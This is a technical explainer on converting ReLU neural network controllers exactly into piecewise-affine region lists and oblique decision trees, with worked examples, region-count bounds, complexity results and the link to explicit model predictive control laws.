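# Exact conversion of ReLU networks into piecewise-affine maps and equivalent decision trees

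## What exact conversion of a ReLU controller means

A feedback controller is a rule that turns the measured state of a machine or process, the *plant*, into a control input. For example, it might turn the angle and speed of a pendulum into a motor torque. The rule can be a neural network. If the network's hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, the network computes a *piecewise-affine* function. The state space divides into finitely many polyhedra (sets with flat faces), and on each polyhedron the control input is an affine function of the state, $u = Cx + d$, where the matrix $C$ and vector $d$ are fixed. Exact conversion means computing these polyhedra and affine functions from the network's weights and writing them as a list or a decision tree, without changing the function the network computes.

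The usual reason to convert a network is verification. *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation* (García Soto and Prabhakar, 2025) converts networks because many methods already exist for proving properties of systems that switch between affine laws. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does so for the same reason, but keeps the original network as the running controller and uses the converted form only for the proofs.

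### From weights to affine laws

A feedforward ReLU network with $L$ layers takes the state as its input, $z_0 = x$, and computes

$$p_i = W_i z_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(0, p_i) \quad (i = 1, \dots, L-1), \qquad u = W_L z_{L-1} + b_L.$$

The matrices $W_i$ hold the weights, the vectors $b_i$ hold the biases, and the maximum acts on each component separately. The entries of $p_i$ are the *pre-activations*. A hidden neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The *activation pattern* at an input specifies which hidden neurons are on, usually as a string of ones and zeros. For $N$ hidden neurons there are $2^N$ such strings, but typically only a small fraction of them occur anywhere in the input space. That fraction depends on the state dimension and on the width and depth of the network.

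A very small controller suffices to check all of this by hand. Its plant has one state and one input,

$$x^+ = 1.2x + u,$$

where $x^+$ is the state one time step later. With $u = 0$ the state grows by a fifth at every step. The controller computes $v = -0.7x$ and clips the result to the interval $[-1, 1]$, as one would for a motor of limited force. *Network A* does this with a single hidden layer of two neurons:

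$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(v+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) - 1.$$

In the matrix notation, $W_1 = (-0.7, -0.7)^\top$, $b_1 = (1, -1)^\top$, $W_2 = (1, -1)$ and $b_2 = -1$.

A ReLU is nonlinear only as long as the sign of its argument is open. Once the sign is known, the ReLU is a multiplication, by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. So fix a pattern, and put its ones and zeros for layer $i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda_i$. Then $z_i = \Lambda_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$, with no maximum left in it, and substitution from the first layer onwards makes every pre-activation an affine function of the state, $p_i = G_i x + g_i$, where

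$$G_1 = W_1, \quad g_1 = b_1, \qquad G_{i+1} = W_{i+1}\Lambda_i G_i, \quad g_{i+1} = W_{i+1}\Lambda_i g_i + b_{i+1}.$$

The recursion ends at the output layer, which gives $C = G_L = W_L\Lambda_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots\Lambda_1 W_1$ and $d = g_L$. Most work on the subject uses this recursion, though the notation varies. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, append a constant 1 to every layer so that weights and biases fit into a single matrix. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extend the recursion to graph networks and other architectures that share weights.

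The law $u = Cx + d$ holds only where the assumed signs are the true ones. For neuron $j$ of layer $i$, let $\lambda_{ij}$ be 1 if the pattern has it on and 0 if it has it off. The sign is right when

$$(1 - 2\lambda_{ij})\,(G_i x + g_i)_j \le 0,$$

which is one linear inequality in $x$, hence a half-space. The intersection of all $N$ half-spaces is the *region* of the pattern: the set of inputs that share it. Strictly, a neuron that is on requires a strict inequality. Vincent and Schwager explain why one may drop the distinction: on the boundary the pre-activation is zero, so the neuron's output is zero whether the mask multiplies it by 1 or by 0. Regions thereby become closed polyhedra that share their faces with their neighbours, and on a shared face the two laws agree.

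For a neuron beyond the first layer, $G_i$ and $g_i$ contain the masks of the earlier layers, so its inequality changes from one pattern to the next. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe this geometrically. The inputs where a first-layer neuron switches form a hyperplane, while those for a deeper neuron form a "bent" hyperplane, which is flat inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where an earlier neuron switches.

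For network A the inequalities are short. The first neuron is on when $-0.7x + 1 > 0$, that is for $x < 10/7$, and the second when $-0.7x - 1 > 0$, that is for $x < -10/7$. Take the pattern 10 (first on, second off). The mask is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, so $C = 1 \cdot (-0.7) = -0.7$ and $d = 1 \cdot 1 - 1 = 0$. The other patterns go the same way:

| Pattern | States | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $x < -10/7$ | $u = 1$ |
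| 10 | $-10/7 \le x < 10/7$ | $u = -0.7x$ |
| 00 | $x \ge 10/7$ | $u = -1$ |
| 01 | none | – |

The pattern 01 would need a state that is both at least $10/7$ and below $-10/7$. Network A therefore has three regions, with boundaries at $x = -10/7$ and $x = 10/7$.

### Regions and pieces

A region belongs to the network, and another network with the same input-output function may have different regions. *Network B* computes the same clipped law with two hidden layers. Its first layer is $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, so that $a_1 - a_2 = v$, and its second layer and output repeat network A:

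$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2 + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2 - 1) - 1.$$

At $x = 0$, one of the neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ turns on and the other turns off. This splits the middle interval into two regions, although the law is $u = -0.7x$ in both. A *piece* is a largest connected set of inputs on which one affine map holds, so it may consist of several regions, as the middle interval does. Networks A and B have the same three pieces.

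The number of regions in network B depends on the definition of "region", and a region count in a paper means little without that definition. Five of B's sixteen conceivable activation patterns occur. Four occur on intervals, and the fifth, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ both off, occurs only at the point $x = 0$. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, along with some small errors caused by confusing them. They prove that the six counts always rank in the same order, with ties possible. From largest to smallest, they count activation patterns, patterns whose region has full dimension, polyhedra in the coarsest valid subdivision, and then regions under three definitions that depend only on where the function is affine. For network B, the counts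 are 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

With two inputs, a piece can also be non-convex, whereas a region is always convex. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with six hidden neurons that computes $\max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1))$. Seven patterns occur, two of them only along a ray. There are three pieces, with the laws $0$, $-x_1$ and $-x_2$. The piece with the law $-x_2$ has an inward corner at the origin, so no single polyhedron can describe it, and the whole function requires a minimum of four. On the ray where $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 \ge 0$, the law $-x_2$ equals $0$. If pieces are defined as closed sets, the piece with the law $0$ therefore includes this ray as a one-dimensional spike extending into the neighbouring piece. Defining pieces as open sets removes the spike.

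Network B is contrived. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights, most regions have distinct gradients, so the number of pieces is close to the number of regions. They name two exceptions. The weights may be in special position, as in B, or a whole layer may be off for some inputs, so that many regions share the same constant output.

### A list and a tree

Conversion can produce two kinds of output. One is a *region list*, which gives the inequalities that define each region, along with its $C$ and $d$. Vincent and Schwager call this the explicit piecewise-affine form, since the network's weights contain the same information only implicitly. The table for network A is a region list with three entries. Lists for larger networks can be very long. Vincent and Schwager report $10^5$ to $10^6$ regions in a given input set for networks of only a few hundred neurons.

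The other product is a decision tree. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, define the kind that conversion needs. Each inner node tests an inequality $P \cdot x + v \le 0$ with its own vector $P$ and number $v$ (not the $v$ of the running example), and each leaf holds an affine function of the input. They treat such a tree as a program of nested if-then-else statements. For network A, the program applies $u = -1$ if $-0.7x + 1 \le 0$, otherwise $u = -0.7x$ if $-0.7x - 1 \le 0$, and $u = 1$ if neither inequality holds. Together, the tests along a path from the root to a leaf are the inequalities of a region.

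These trees are *oblique*, meaning that a test may involve all inputs at once. Standard decision trees in statistics compare a single input with a threshold, so their boundaries run parallel to the axes. In the worked example of Orfanos and Lelis, a network with two inputs, the root test is $-2.7x_1 - 0.8x_2 - 0.4 \le 0$. Its boundary is a slanted line, which a finite tree of single-input tests can only approximate with a staircase. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, conclude that an exact tree has to use several inputs per test, and they concede that this makes it hard to read directly. The difference does not appear in the running example because, with one state, every linear inequality is a threshold on $x$.

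### What "exact" covers

A conversion is exact on a domain if the list or tree and the network give the same output for every input in that domain, in real arithmetic. For fully connected ReLU networks the domain can be the whole input space: Orfanos and Lelis prove equality for any input by induction over the layers, and Villani and McBurney state it for all of $\mathbb{R}^n$. Control usually requires only a bounded set of states, and restricting the domain to that set can shorten the result considerably. On the domain $[-1, 1]$, network A has a single region, and $u = -0.7x$ is an exact conversion. At $x = 2$ the same formula gives $-1.4$ but the network gives $-1$, so an exactness claim is incomplete without its domain. The definition specifies real arithmetic because a computer that multiplies the masked matrices together in advance rounds differently from one that evaluates the network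 layer by layer.

Unlike exact conversion, distillation trains a tree or another simple model to imitate the network's outputs on a sample of inputs. Imitation alone gives no guarantee about the simple model's outputs on other inputs. Chang and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform worse than the original network, and that how to measure the quality of the approximation is an open problem.

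Exactness means only that the converted form computes the same function as the network. If training left the network with a bad control law in some region of the state space, the converted form has the same bad law there, but with explicit boundaries and an explicit formula that one can inspect.

The property also depends on the activation function. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) claims an equivalent tree for networks with any activation, but notes that smooth functions such as tanh require infinitely many branches at a single neuron, and recommends piecewise-linear substitutes. A controller that applies a smooth function only to its output still has an exact tree. Monke and colleagues leave that function out of the tree and apply it to the value at the leaf, so a tanh output gives laws of the form $\tanh(Cx + d)$. Chang and colleagues treat controllers that choose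 the action with the largest output from a finite set. Comparing two outputs within a region is again a linear inequality, so the tree gets further tests and its leaves hold actions instead of affine laws.

### The closed loop

The plant together with its controller, seen as one dynamical system, is the *closed loop*. Let the plant be linear, $x^+ = Ax + Bu$ (these matrices have nothing to do with the names of the two networks). On a region where the controller applies $u = Cx + d$, substitution gives

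$$x^+ = Ax + B(Cx + d) = (A + BC)x + Bd.$$

This holds for one step from any state in the region. The next state may lie in a different region, and then that region's $C$ and $d$ apply. García Soto and Prabhakar call the whole a switched affine system. In the running example $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1$, so

$$x^+ = \begin{cases} 1.2x + 1 & x < -10/7 \\ 0.5x & -10/7 \le x < 10/7 \\ 1.2x - 1 & x \ge 10/7. \end{cases}$$

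From $x = 2$ the state goes to $1.4$, then to $0.7$ and $0.35$. At $x = 10/7$ the middle and right-hand formulas both give $5/7$ because the network is continuous. In the two outer regions $C = 0$, so the plant keeps its growth factor of 1.2 and the controller adds only a constant.

García Soto and Prabhakar give an example with two states and two inputs:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.17 & 0.17 \\ 0.41 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.32 \\ 0.66 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.86 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.86 \end{pmatrix}.$$

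All biases are zero, which makes the origin an equilibrium, and the two output neurons are ReLUs as well, so the pattern has four entries. Where all four are on, the masks are identity matrices and

$$C = W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.252 & -0.952 \\ 0.952 & 0.252 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A + BC \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.185 & 0.060 \\ 0.100 & -0.044 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The region is a cone. Two of its four inequalities imply the other two, and those two simplify to $-x_1 \le x_2 \le 0.265\,x_1$, where 0.265 is rounded.

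If the plant is nonlinear, $x^+ = f(x, u)$, conversion still replaces the controller by an affine law on each region, but the closed loop there, $x^+ = f(x, Cx + d)$, keeps all the nonlinearity of $f$. For a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, the torque law is affine in angle and speed, but the gravity term still contains the sine of the angle. If the effect of the input depends on the state, as with a rudder that works better at higher speed, the closed loop also multiplies $Cx + d$ by a function of the state. Methods for piecewise-affine systems then no longer apply directly. Vincent and Schwager address this by also training a ReLU network on the dynamics, for a torque-controlled pendulum among other systems. A ReLU network fed into another is again a ReLU network, so the learned model together with a ReLU controller is piecewise affine. The conversion is then exact for the learned model,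 whose fit to the real pendulum has to be checked separately.

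## How state dimension, width and depth set the number of regions

Whether a controller is small enough to convert depends mainly on how many regions its network has, and one can estimate this number before extracting any regions. The estimate needs the number $n$ of network inputs, the number $H$ of hidden layers ($L-1$ in the earlier notation) and the widths of those layers. Every input value counts towards $n$, so a controller that receives four states and two reference values has $n = 6$. As a guide to what is feasible, Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, listed every region of small trained networks with up to about five million regions, and their largest runs took up to twelve hours on 32 processors.

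### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, each neuron switches between inactive and active at a hyperplane in the input space. The number of regions is therefore the number of parts into which $m$ hyperplanes divide $n$-dimensional space. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) posed the problem this way for ReLU networks.

Let $R(m,n)$ be the largest possible number of parts. Take one hyperplane away, and the other $m-1$ leave at most $R(m-1,n)$ parts. Now put it back. The hyperplane is itself a space of dimension $n-1$, and the others cut it into at most $R(m-1,n-1)$ patches. Each patch lies inside one existing part and splits it in two, so

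$$R(m,n) = R(m-1,n) + R(m-1,n-1), \qquad R(0,n) = R(m,0) = 1.$$

Binomial coefficients obey the same rule, $\binom{m}{k} = \binom{m-1}{k} + \binom{m-1}{k-1}$, and summing it over $k$ gives the solution:

$$R(m,n) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{m}{k}.$$

Network A has two neurons and one input, and $1 + 2 = 3$ is indeed its number of regions. Three lines in a plane give $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$. The hyperplanes reach the maximum if they are in general position, which means roughly that none are parallel and no more than $n$ of them pass through one point. For 32 neurons and two inputs the sum is $1 + 32 + 496 = 529$. With more inputs it grows as follows:

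| Inputs $n$ | Last term $\binom{32}{n}$ | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 496 | 529 |
| 4 | 35,960 | 41,449 |
| 6 | 906,192 | 1,149,017 |
| 12 | 225,792,840 | 462,411,533 |

A controller with 32 neurons and six inputs is thus small enough to convert. With twelve inputs, it has about ninety times as many regions as the largest networks that Gaines and Bi enumerated. For a single control input, each law has 13 numbers, and the laws alone take up 48 gigabytes at eight bytes per number.

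For $m$ much larger than $n$, the last term dominates and the sum grows roughly like $m^n/n!$. Doubling the width to 64 multiplies the count by about 4 at $n = 2$ (to 2,081) and by about 72 at $n = 6$ (to 83,278,001). If $n$ is at least $m$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^m$, so every pattern can occur.

For a trained network with one hidden layer, the formula normally gives the actual count, because trained weights almost never put hyperplanes in special position. Gaines and Bi trained networks with 16 hidden neurons and two to five inputs, and their average counts were within 0.2 of the formula's 137, 697, 2,517 and 6,885. They also trained a network with eight inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons on Californian house prices, and stopped searching for its regions after finding eight million. The formula gives about 1.5 trillion for that network, so they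 could not have listed them all.

Structured weights can reduce the number of regions. Suppose a controller for six states computes a single number $v = k^\top x$ and clips it as network A does. Its two hyperplanes are parallel, so it has three regions instead of four. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) handles such cases by stopping the sum at the rank of the weight matrix $W_1$, which is 1 here. The same correction applies to a controller that reads four states and four reference values but uses only their differences. It has eight inputs, but $W_1$ has rank 4, so the formula for four inputs applies.

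### Why depth can multiply the count

A neuron in a later layer can switch in several places, and each place can split further regions. The smallest example is the tent map on the interval $[0,1]$,

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the right half. It takes two neurons and has two intervals. Now feed the output into a second copy of the same layer. Its second neuron is on where $T(x) > \tfrac12$, that is for $\tfrac14 < x < \tfrac34$, so this one neuron adds two boundaries, whereas a first-layer neuron with one input can add only one. The composed map $T(T(x))$ has four intervals and takes the value 0.8 at four places, $x = 0.2$, $0.3$, $0.7$ and $0.8$. A third layer adds boundaries at $\tfrac18, \tfrac38, \tfrac58$ and $\tfrac78$. Each layer doubles the number of intervals, so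 $H$ layers give $2^H$. Ten layers use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 intervals, while a single hidden layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as folding the input space: a layer maps several parts of the space onto the same values, and any boundary that a later layer adds there appears in each of those parts. They extend the construction to $n$ inputs by dividing each hidden layer except the last into $n$ groups of neurons. Each group folds one coordinate $\lfloor m_i/n \rfloor$ times, where $m_i$ is the width of layer $i$ and the brackets mean rounding down. The last hidden layer then cuts the folded space with hyperplanes in general position, and every fold repeats the cut. For layers at least as wide as the input, the maximal number of regions is therefore at least

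$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{H-1} \left\lfloor \frac{m_i}{n} \right\rfloor^{n}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{m_H}{j}.$$

This is a lower bound on the maximum number of regions. Some choice of weights reaches it, but a given controller may have far fewer regions. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small change in the weights does not destroy full-dimensional regions, so randomly drawn weights reach the same count with positive, though possibly tiny, probability.

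The upper bound of Serra and colleagues starts from the fact that a deeper neuron's boundary is flat inside any one region of the earlier layers. There the one-layer formula applies again, and multiplying the formulas for all layers already gives a valid bound. Serra and colleagues tighten it with an argument about dimension. If only three neurons of a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most three dimensions, and no later layer can recover the lost ones. Their bound is

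$$\sum_{(j_1,\dots,j_H)\in J}\ \prod_{l=1}^{H} \binom{m_l}{j_l}, \qquad 0 \le j_l \le \min\{n,\ m_1 - j_1,\ \dots,\ m_{l-1} - j_{l-1},\ m_l\},$$

where $J$ contains all whole-number tuples that satisfy the inequalities on the right. In the proof, $j_l$ is the number of neurons of layer $l$ that are off, so $m_l - j_l$ limits the dimension that remains. For network B, with two layers of two neurons and one input, the bound is $3 \cdot 3 = 9$, against the four intervals it has. With one input and at least three neurons in every layer, the bound is exact and equals $\prod_l (m_l + 1)$.

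Rearranging the 32 neurons of the earlier table into two layers of 16 gives these values:

| Inputs $n$ | One layer of 32 | Two layers of 16, lower bound on the maximum | Two layers of 16, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 8,768 | 18,769 |
| 4 | 41,449 | 644,352 | 6,335,289 |
| 6 | 1,149,017 | 953,152 | 221,801,449 |
| 12 | 462,411,533 | 64,839 | 2,447,209,777 |

At two or four inputs, the second layer raises the possible count at least fifteenfold. At twelve inputs, the lower bound shows no gain from the second layer, because dividing 16 neurons among 12 coordinates leaves only one neuron for each, and one neuron cannot fold a coordinate. Serra and colleagues prove that if $n$ is at least the total number of neurons, which is rare in controllers, a single layer can even have more regions than any division of the same neurons into several layers of equal width.

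The order of the layers also matters if one of them is narrower than the input. For six inputs and 32 neurons, the upper bound is 7,986,848 regions with 28 neurons in the first layer and 4 in the second. With 4 in the first and 28 in the second, it is 41,449, the same as for one layer of 32 neurons with four inputs, because the first layer compresses the six inputs into four numbers. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. But a controller with this narrow first layer can respond to only four combinations of its six inputs.

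### Exponential or polynomial

Some papers correctly call the number of regions exponential and others correctly call it polynomial, because they refer to different variables. For a network with $n$ inputs and $H$ layers of $m$ neurons each, if $n$ and $H$ are fixed, the maximum number of regions grows no faster than a constant times $m^{Hn}$. This is polynomial in the width, but the exponent increases with both the number of layers and the number of inputs. With two layers, doubling the width from 16 to 32 raises the upper bound on the number of regions from 18,769 to 279,841 at $n = 2$, a factor of about 15. At $n = 4$, the same change raises it by a factor of about 271.

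The maximum number of regions can grow exponentially as layers are added at fixed width, as it does for the tent map. It also grows exponentially if inputs and neurons increase together. Serra and colleagues show that networks with $H$ layers of width $m$ can reach on the order of $2^{2Hm/3}$ regions when $n \ge m/3$. In a controller designed for conversion, removing an input lowers the worst-case exponent by $H$, and removing a layer lowers it by $n$. Narrowing the layers reduces only the base.

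### What trained networks have

Trained networks usually stay far below these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick bounded the expected number of patterns at random initialisation by a quantity that grows like $N^n$, where $N$ is the total number of hidden neurons. The constants depend on the distribution of the weights and biases, but the exponent no longer depends on the depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the assumptions behind this result as mild. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the count kept the same order of growth during training.

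The one-layer formula with $N$ neurons also grows like $N^n$, which suggests a rule of thumb: ignore the layers and put the total number of neurons into the one-layer formula. The counts of Gaines and Bi allow a test. They trained networks with one to four hidden layers to separate three clusters of synthetic points and then listed all regions in the whole input space. For layers of 16 neurons, their averages compare with the formula like this:

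| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions counted | One-layer formula, same number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 541 | 529 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,128 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 4 | 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 5 | 4 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 |

The formula's predictions are close to the measured counts for two inputs and within a factor of two for five, but they are too high when layers are very narrow. With five inputs and four layers of 4 neurons, the formula predicts 6,885 regions, while the measured average was 1,207. With two inputs and two layers of 16 neurons, suitable weights can give at least 8,768 regions, but training produced 541.

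These networks were classifiers trained for only ten passes through the data. A controller trained for much longer, or for a task that calls for sharp switching, may deviate more from the rule. The rule is accurate enough to distinguish ten thousand regions from ten billion, which is usually the distinction that matters, but a guarantee requires the upper bound.

Gaines and Bi also prove that, for all weights except degenerate ones, a region has on average at most $2n$ neighbours, whatever the width and depth. Each neighbour lies across one face, so a region needs on average at most $2n$ of its $N$ inequalities. For a controller with four inputs and 64 neurons, that is an average of at most eight inequalities out of 64. Each inequality takes five numbers, and so does the law for a single control input. A list of 624,000 regions then takes about 225 megabytes, which is fine on a desktop computer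 but a problem on a small embedded one. In their tests on three real data sets, however, regions that contained training data tended to have more than $2n$ neighbours. If the same holds for controllers, the regions in regular use have longer descriptions than the rest.

The shortest route between the two regions that lie furthest apart crosses at most $(m+1)^H$ boundaries, where $m$ is the width of the widest layer, and this bound does not depend on $n$. In the trained networks with four layers of 16 neurons, Gaines and Bi estimated that this route crosses between 70 and 82 boundaries on average for every input dimension from two to five, although the number of regions rose from about two thousand to five million. Large partitions are therefore hard for methods that move from neighbour to neighbour because there are so many regions to visit, not because the routes are long.

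### Why there is no quick exact count

Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute the exact number of regions from the weights of an arbitrary network. Even with one hidden layer, exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region, which means it is at least as hard as counting the true-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. This is consistent with the one-layer formula, which is quick to evaluate, because the proof uses hyperplanes that all pass through the origin, a special position in which the formula gives only an upper bound. For a trained one-layer controller with generic weights and biases, the formula remains exact on the whole input space.

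Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding whether a network has more than one piece is already NP-complete for two hidden layers. They translate a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula, and positive near each satisfying assignment otherwise. With three or more hidden layers, the network has one piece if the formula has no solution and at least $2^n + 1$ pieces if it has one. A fast algorithm that estimated the number of pieces to within a factor smaller than $2^n + 1$ would therefore also decide whether the formula has a solution.

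The consequences for a particular controller are limited. Hardness results concern worst-case networks, and controllers are not trained to encode logic problems. Stargalla and colleagues' lower bound on running time for two or more layers grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is small in many control problems. Their results on deciding and approximating the number of regions cover pieces and other definitions based only on the function, but not activation patterns, which determine the length of an unmerged region list.

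The regions of a small network can be counted exactly by brute force, using linear programs to test whether each of the $2^N$ strings of ones and zeros has a region. Twenty neurons give about a million strings. Serra and colleagues avoid testing every string by writing the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with one zero-or-one variable per neuron. A solver then enumerates all combinations that inputs in a bounded set produce. They used this method to count the regions of digit classifiers with 22 neurons in two hidden layers, and found that the counts followed the bottleneck effect of their bound. The solver still has to find the patterns one at a time, so counting the regions of a network with a billion of them is as impractical as converting it.

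### Estimating the count for a given controller

All the formulas above count regions in the whole input space. Restricting the domain to the controller's operating range removes every neuron that does not switch inside it. For a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r_i$, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ lies between

$$w^\top c + b - \sum_i |w_i|\,r_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad w^\top c + b + \sum_i |w_i|\,r_i.$$

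If a neuron's minimum and maximum pre-activations over the box have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off there and is not counted. For network A on the domain $[-2, 1]$, $v = -0.7x$ lies between $-0.7$ and $1.4$, so $v + 1$ is always positive and the first neuron stays on. The second neuron's pre-activation, $v - 1$, lies between $-1.7$ and $0.4$, so that neuron still switches. One switching neuron gives two regions, which matches the table of network A's laws. If 12 of the 32 neurons in a controller with four inputs are fixed, the bound on the number of regions falls from 41,449 to 6,196.

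For deeper layers, one computes each layer's intervals from those of the previous layer. This calculation treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently, which makes the intervals wider than necessary, so it may miss some fixed neurons. It never classifies a switching neuron as fixed, so the resulting count is still a valid upper bound.

Sampling gives a lower bound on the number of regions, since random points miss small ones. One draws many states from the operating range, evaluates the network at each and counts the distinct activation patterns. This takes minutes even for large networks and needs no linear programs. For the tent map with ten layers, 1,000 random points in $[0,1]$ find on average about 640 of the 1,024 intervals. The share of samples whose pattern occurs only once estimates how much of the domain lies in regions that the sample has missed. In this example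 it is about 38 percent.

A low share does not prove completeness, because regions of tiny volume hardly affect it. On the domain $[-1.43, 1.43]$, network A has all three of its regions, but the two outer ones are slivers between the boundaries at $\pm 10/7 \approx \pm 1.4286$ and the ends of the domain. A sample of 1,000 random states has about a 37 percent chance of missing both slivers, in which case the controller looks like a single linear law.

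One can also record the patterns along simulated trajectories of the closed loop. The running example's trajectory from $x = 2$ begins with the patterns 00, 10, 10 and 10, and never enters the region with pattern 11, which contains only negative states. A stable closed loop spends most of its time near the equilibrium, so trajectories oversample the few regions there. The number of distinct patterns recorded indicates how many laws the controller uses in ordinary operation, which can be far fewer than the operating range contains. A proof for the whole range still has to cover the regions that no simulation entered. If sampling alone finds tens of millions of patterns, a complete list for that domain is infeasible, and either the domain or the network has to be smaller.

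## ReLU networks that reproduce an explicit model predictive control law

Model predictive control (MPC) produces piecewise-affine controllers without a neural network, so a network can be compared with a known control law. At every time step, an MPC controller uses a model to predict the plant's next $T$ states, where $T$ is the *horizon*. It finds the lowest-cost input sequence that satisfies all constraints, applies only the first input, and repeats the calculation from the next measured state. Because this calculation takes time, engineers traditionally used MPC for slow systems such as chemical plants (Karg and Lucia, 2018, *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*).

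For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the problem is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\; x_T^\top P x_T + \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left(x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k\right), \qquad x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k,\quad x_0 = x,$$

with linear inequalities on the states and inputs. The matrices $P$ and $Q$ penalise states away from the origin, and $R$, which is positive definite, penalises large inputs. Bemporad and colleagues proved in 2002 that the optimal first input is a continuous piecewise-affine function of the measured state $x$. One can therefore compute it in advance for all states, and the result is the *explicit MPC law*.

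### Why the optimal law is piecewise affine

The plant equation expresses every predicted state through $x$ and the inputs. Substituting it leaves a quadratic program in the stacked inputs $U = (u_0, \dots, u_{T-1})$:

$$\min_U\; U^\top F U + x^\top G U \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad EU \le c + Sx.$$

If we know which constraints are active at the optimum (hold with equality), the optimality conditions are linear equations in $U$ and one multiplier per active constraint, and $x$ enters them linearly. Solving them gives $U$ and the multipliers as affine functions of $x$. The solution is valid where the multipliers are non-negative and the inactive constraints hold. These conditions are linear inequalities in $x$, so the valid states form a polyhedron. Each active set thus determines an affine function and the polyhedron where it applies, as an activation pattern does in a ReLU network. There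 are finitely many active sets, so the optimal $U$ has finitely many affine pieces. Because $F$ is positive definite, each state has only one optimal $U$, so the pieces agree where their polyhedra meet and the whole function is continuous.

The running example is an MPC law with horizon one. Its cost is $7(1.2x+u)^2 + 5u^2$, subject to $|u| \le 1$, so $P = 7$ and $R = 5$. Multiplying out gives

$$12u^2 + 16.8\,xu + 10.08\,x^2.$$

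With no active constraint, the derivative $24u + 16.8x$ must be zero, so $u = -0.7x$, which satisfies the limits for $|x| \le 10/7$. If the constraint $u \le 1$ is active, the condition becomes $24 + 16.8x + \mu = 0$, and the multiplier $\mu = -24 - 16.8x$ is non-negative exactly when $x \le -10/7$. By symmetry, $u = -1$ for $x \ge 10/7$, which completes the clipped law that network A computes.

A longer horizon can add regions without changing the control input. Suppose $T = 2$ and the intermediate state has weight $Q = 2.8$. The optimal first input is still the clipped law, but the second input reaches its limit only for $|x| \ge 85/42 \approx 2.02$. Each outer interval therefore splits in two, and the solution has five regions with three laws for $u_0$. Each of the two inputs can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or between them, which gives $3^2 = 9$ conceivable active sets, of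 which five occur. A horizon of ten gives 59,049 conceivable sets. Karg and Lucia call the exponential growth of the number of regions with the horizon and the number of constraints the main drawback of explicit MPC.

Constraints on the states also limit the domain of the MPC law, which is undefined at states from which no input sequence satisfies the constraints. A network gives an output for every state, so it can equal the MPC law only on the set of feasible states.

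### From a given law to a network

Karg and Lucia prove that ReLU networks can represent every explicit MPC law exactly on a bounded domain. They treat each component of the control input as a separate scalar law. By an older theorem, every continuous piecewise-affine scalar law is a difference $\gamma(x) - \eta(x)$ of two convex piecewise-affine functions. Each convex function is the maximum of its affine pieces, and by a lemma of Hanin, a ReLU network with $K$ hidden layers of $n+1$ neurons each can compute the maximum of $K$ affine functions of $n$ inputs. A controller with $m$ control inputs therefore needs $2m$ such networks. The lemma assumes inputs between 0 and 1 and positive outputs, so Karg and Lucia first rescale the states and control inputs.

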